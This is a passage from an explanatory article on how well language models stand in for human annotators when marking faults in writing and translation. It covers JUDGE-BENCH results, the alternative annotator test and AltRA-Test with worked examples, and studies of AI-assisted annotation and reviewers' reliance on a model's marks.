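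The person who designed the labels did the same task three times over several months, placing the boundaries fairly consistently (kappa 0.47 to 0.73) but often changing the labels (0.17 to 0.29). Shvets treats stable boundaries with unstable labels as a sign of human reading, but one reader is far too few to establish that. The comparison also favours the models, which repeated the task almost immediately. Marking faults is probably less stable than dividing a story, because the annotator must also decide how much of the text to mark.

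Changing the prompt can alter which passages a model marks more than running the same prompt again does. In the slop study, adding worked examples to the prompt changed roughly a third of the text that GPT-5 marked. In the Yandex comparison of translation judges, a better prompt raised GPT-5.2's agreement with linguists so much that its marks must have changed substantially.

Much less is known about new versions of a model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compares judges across sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax, but it covers the judges' verdicts, not the spans they flag. The MiniMax releases also differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show what caused a change in verdicts.

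Users can measure the stability of a model's marks without human annotators by running the model twice on the same texts and calculating F1 between the two sets of marks. The check is worth repeating whenever the prompt or model changes. If the marks differ a lot between runs, a drop in the number of flagged passages doesn't show that the writing has improved.

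## When a model may stand in for a human annotator

A company that wants a model to do an annotator's work might look for a published test in which the model agreed well with people. One such result is weak evidence about any other task. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, had 11 models repeat the human judgments in 20 existing collections, more than 70,000 items in all. They call the set JUDGE-BENCH. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, which had the best averages:

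| What GPT-4o judged | Measure | GPT-4o and people | One person and the combined ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Chatbot replies, by category | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translations, 2020 | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| English–German translations, 2023 | Correlation | 0.22 | – |

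GPT-4o nearly matched a person on the summaries but did worse than chance on safety. Even for the same language pair, its judgments correlated much less with people's on the 2023 translations than on those from 2020. No model was best at everything. On the SummEval summaries, the open model Mixtral 8x22B had a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4o. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

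On scoring tasks, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, though they call this speculative. The experts and non-experts apparently rated different collections, so the experts' tasks may simply have been harder. In Narayanan's comparison, where both groups rated the same summaries, the result was the opposite. Still, a publisher that wants a model to match its editors can't assume that one that agrees with crowdworkers will do so.

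The last column of the table also slightly overstates people's agreement with the combined ratings, because those ratings include each person's own. A fairer comparison would exclude that person's ratings from the combined ones.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a test on this idea. It asks whether a model represents a group of annotators about as well as one of the group's own members does. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 texts. The steps are:

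1. Leave out one annotator, A.
2. For each text, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as A. Whichever of the two has the higher share is closer on that text. (For numerical scores, the test uses the size of the differences.)
3. Calculate ρf, the share of texts on which the model was at least as close as A, and ρh, the share on which A was at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both.
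4. Test whether ρf is significantly greater than ρh − ε. The margin ε allows for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
5. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it wins at least half of the comparisons.

The significance test in step 4 is a paired t-test:

t = (ρh − ρf − ε) / (s / √n)

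Here n is the number of texts, and s is the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 where A is closer, −1 where the model is closer and 0 for a tie.

Suppose A, B, C and a model each label 100 articles as slop or not slop. With three people and two labels, only two kinds of article affect the result. If the model disagrees with all three people, each of them is closer than the model. If one person disagrees with the other two and the model, the model is closer than that person. Everything else is a tie. Say the model is alone in its verdict on 15 articles, A on 12, B on 9 and C on 2:

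| Person left out | Person closer | Model closer | ρf | ρh | p, margin 0.2 | p, margin 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 12 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| B | 15 | 9 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.003 | 0.21 |
| C | 15 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.78 |

A small p means the result would be unlikely if the model fell short by the whole margin. The test corrects for making three comparisons, and after that correction C's p of 0.04 is too large to count. With the margin for experts, the model therefore beats A and B, wins two-thirds of the comparisons and passes. With the margin for crowdworkers, it beats none of the three and fails.

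The labels are identical in both cases, and the model was a worse match than any of the three people. It passed only because of the margin allowed for cost. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that the researcher can justify, but on their ten datasets almost every model passed when the margin was above 0.3 and almost every model failed when it was below 0.05. It therefore helps to check the margin before relying on a report that a model passed.

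A model that misses rare faults can also pass the test. In SummEval, 89% of the summaries received the top score for consistency from a majority of the experts. Mistral 7B, a small model, also gave mostly top scores and passed on consistency, although its scores across all four qualities had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass. To correct for this, they weight each text by the rarity of its majority label, so that the few bad summaries count as much in total as the many good ones. The weighted version is the better choice for finding bad text.

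### When people barely agree

Passing the test means little if the human labels are mostly noise. Calderon and colleagues warn that a developer could even hire weak annotators to help a model pass. They ask researchers to report how much the human annotators agree with each other, and to use a margin below 0.1 when that agreement is low.

The problem is easier to see in their newer test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026). It draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. It repeats this on hundreds of random resamples of the texts. The model passes if, in at least 95% of them, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). The Apple translation study made a similar substitution, but *AltRA-Test* adds this margin and works even if different people labeled different texts.

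A model that guesses at random reduces alpha by about two-thirds, because only one of the three pairs of labels still comes from two people. If the human alpha is 0.60, it falls by 0.40, but the test allows a fall of only 0.04. If the human alpha is 0.10, it falls by about 0.07, and the test allows 0.09. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, random models began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so they recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. The copy-editors' kappas for slop were between −0.12 and 0.11, so a model could pass on those labels by guessing.

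Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset. The pass rate rose to 47% when each combination used the best of up to five prompting methods, but choosing the method on the same items used for the test inflates that figure. Results depended more on the task than on the model, with every model passing on the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none passing on persuasion.

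One dataset of small photographs had correct answers that were independent of the annotators. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are right 94% of the time, as they were here. But the test can't detect an error that people and the model share. For example, a model that overlooked the false Olympic claim in SummEval, as all three developers did, would do better on that summary than one that caught it.

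### Adapting the test to spans

Both tests compare one label or score per text. For marked passages, a researcher could replace the share of matching labels with the average span F1 between the model and each remaining annotator. Calderon and colleagues allow such a similarity score for free-text answers. No one seems to have published results from this approach for faults in writing, and several problems would need solving first.

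The main problem is unmarked text, which can make a model that never marks anything look almost as good as a human annotator. Suppose B and C leave 80 of 100 articles unmarked. A marks something in 15 of those 80, and A's marks overlap with theirs in 16 of the other 20. The model would beat A on 15 articles and lose on 16. Reporting the result separately for articles in which B or C marked something would show the model losing to A on 16 of those 20 and winning none.

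Exact ties would also become rare. An F1 win of 0.41 to 0.40 would count as much as one of 0.90 to 0.10, so the researcher would have to decide how large a difference matters. The test also needs three independent annotations of every text, which few span studies have. In the slop study, only 45 of the 150 articles were read by all three editors. Treating each paragraph as a separate text would give a larger sample, but paragraphs from one article share a writer and a topic, so the p-values would be too small.

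### Letting the model mark first

A model that fails such a test may still be useful if a person corrects its marks. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had GPT-4 mark errors in English–German translations before professional translators saw them. The translators could delete, change or add marks before scoring each passage themselves. Other annotators had marked the same translations under ESA without AI help.

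| | Without help | With GPT-4's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked errors per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Seconds per passage | 58 | 52 |
| Planted errors found | 56% | 71% |

The translators worked only about 10% faster. Zouhar and colleagues emphasize that the time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but most of that drop comes from errors GPT-4 had already marked. (Dividing 58 seconds by 0.45 errors gives 129 seconds, so they must have calculated the 71 differently.) According to *Error Span Annotation* (2024), ESA without a model is 32% faster than MQM, so dropping the error categories saved more time than adding a model.

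The larger saving comes from skipping passages in which GPT-4 marked no errors. These made up 24% of all passages, and the translators also found no errors in 88% of them. Giving all these passages a perfect score, without paying anyone to read them, changed the order of only one pair in the ranking of the 13 sets of translations. Skipping them is therefore sensible for comparing translation systems. An editor who wants to find errors would miss the ones that the translators found in the other 12%, or about 3% of all passages.

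Riley and colleagues had professionals revise marks from three sources without telling them which source it was:

| Source of the earlier marks | Kept unchanged | Changed | Deleted | Added, as a share of earlier marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same person | 81–83% | 6–8% | 10–11% | 30–41% |
| Another professional | 62–67% | 12–13% | 21–25% | 55–59% |
| A program (GPT-4 or Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 48% | 23–28% | 25–29% | 174–202% |

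Across Chinese–English and English–German, people who started from a program's marks ended with roughly 2.5 to 2.8 times as many as the program had made. When they worked from scratch, they had marked 2.7 times as many as the programs, so seeing a short list apparently didn't stop them from looking for more.

Riley and colleagues tested whether the programs' marks improved the annotators' work by comparing it with annotations that only people had made and revised. In English–German, starting from a program's marks raised character F1 from 0.384 to 0.401 in one comparison and from 0.368 to 0.428 in another. In Chinese–English, the gains were zero and 0.043. These improvements are small, but the annotators also worked 2% to 12% faster. Both programs are now old, and better first marks might help more.

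### Whether people adopt the model's marks

Zouhar and colleagues found little sign that tired or hurried reviewers accept whatever the model has marked. Their translators made as many corrections at the end of the task as at the beginning. The translators accepted 84% of GPT-4's marks just before a passage where GPT-4 had missed a planted error, and 73% just after it, so they seem to have noticed the miss and become more careful.

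Reviewers who were shown GPT-4's error markings also found more of the planted errors than people working without help, even though GPT-4 had not marked those errors. But the planted errors were obvious. In one, a sentence about postponing a meeting ended with "squirrels are never". A reviewer who spots that could still overlook a subtle mistranslation that the model missed.

Riley and colleagues tested the opposite danger by adding false marks to one document in each language pair. Each mark labelled as a major error a word or two that no annotator had objected to. On average, the professionals kept 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. The medians were 9% and 14%, and one person kept 79%. Most reviewers were careful, but a company that relies on a single reviewer could get one who accepts most false marks. Random marks are also easy to reject. A model's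 own false alarms usually have some plausible basis, so reviewers may accept more of them.

Crowdworkers on subjective tasks were much more easily influenced. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators, some of whom saw a model's suggested labels. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster, and shifted their labels towards the model's. Annotators judging whether a paragraph is dull have no source text to check a suggestion against, as translators do. This experiment is therefore probably the better guide for slop and style, even though it didn't involve marking spans.

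Labels that people have revised after seeing a model's output are also unsuitable for testing that model. In the same experiment, using such labels as the reference raised the models' F1 by up to 0.56 on some labels. A smaller effect would occur even with careful reviewers. If half of a model's 100 marks are wrong, and the reviewer keeps all the correct ones and a quarter of the wrong ones, the model's precision appears to be 62% when it is really 50%.

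Annotators also agree more with each other when GPT-4 helps them, largely because they start from the same GPT-4 list. When Zouhar and colleagues calculated scores from the marks, the correlation between two annotators was 0.33 without help and 0.67 with it. The correlation between the scores they gave directly rose less, from 0.38 to 0.53.

One safeguard is to show annotators the model's answer only after they have given their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling speakers' attributes, used this order. The model still detected some things the annotators had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. This order saves no time on the first reading, but it gives the company independent human annotations for testing the model.

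### Testing a model on one's own texts

Because results vary widely by task, a user needs to test the model on a sample of the texts it will handle. At least three people of the kind whose judgment the model is meant to replace should mark the sample independently, without seeing the model's marks. A company with only one trusted editor can use a variant of the test by Calderon and colleagues, which compares how well the model and a less expert annotator match that editor. A weak annotator would make the model look good, so the company should choose someone it would consider hiring.

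The company should first check how well the human annotators agree. If their alpha is below 0.2, it should clarify the guidelines or choose a narrower fault before it tests any model. It can then score each person against the others and the model against each person, using the same overlap rule and the same way of combining texts, as Schmidtová and colleagues did for hotel highlights. This comparison should exclude any texts used to adjust the prompt.

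The company also needs precision and recall for the bad texts alone, and measuring these takes a larger sample than the 100 or so items that Omar and colleagues found are often enough for a decision about replacement. If one text in ten is bad, 100 texts contain only ten bad ones, and a model that finds five of them might have a true recall from about 24% to 76%. If it finds half of 100 bad texts, the range is about 40% to 60%, but a random sample would need about 1,000 texts to contain that many bad ones. Drafts that editors have rejected can supply more bad texts for measuring recall, as long as they have the same kinds of fault as new bad texts. Precision must still be measured on a random sample, because it depends on how common bad texts are.
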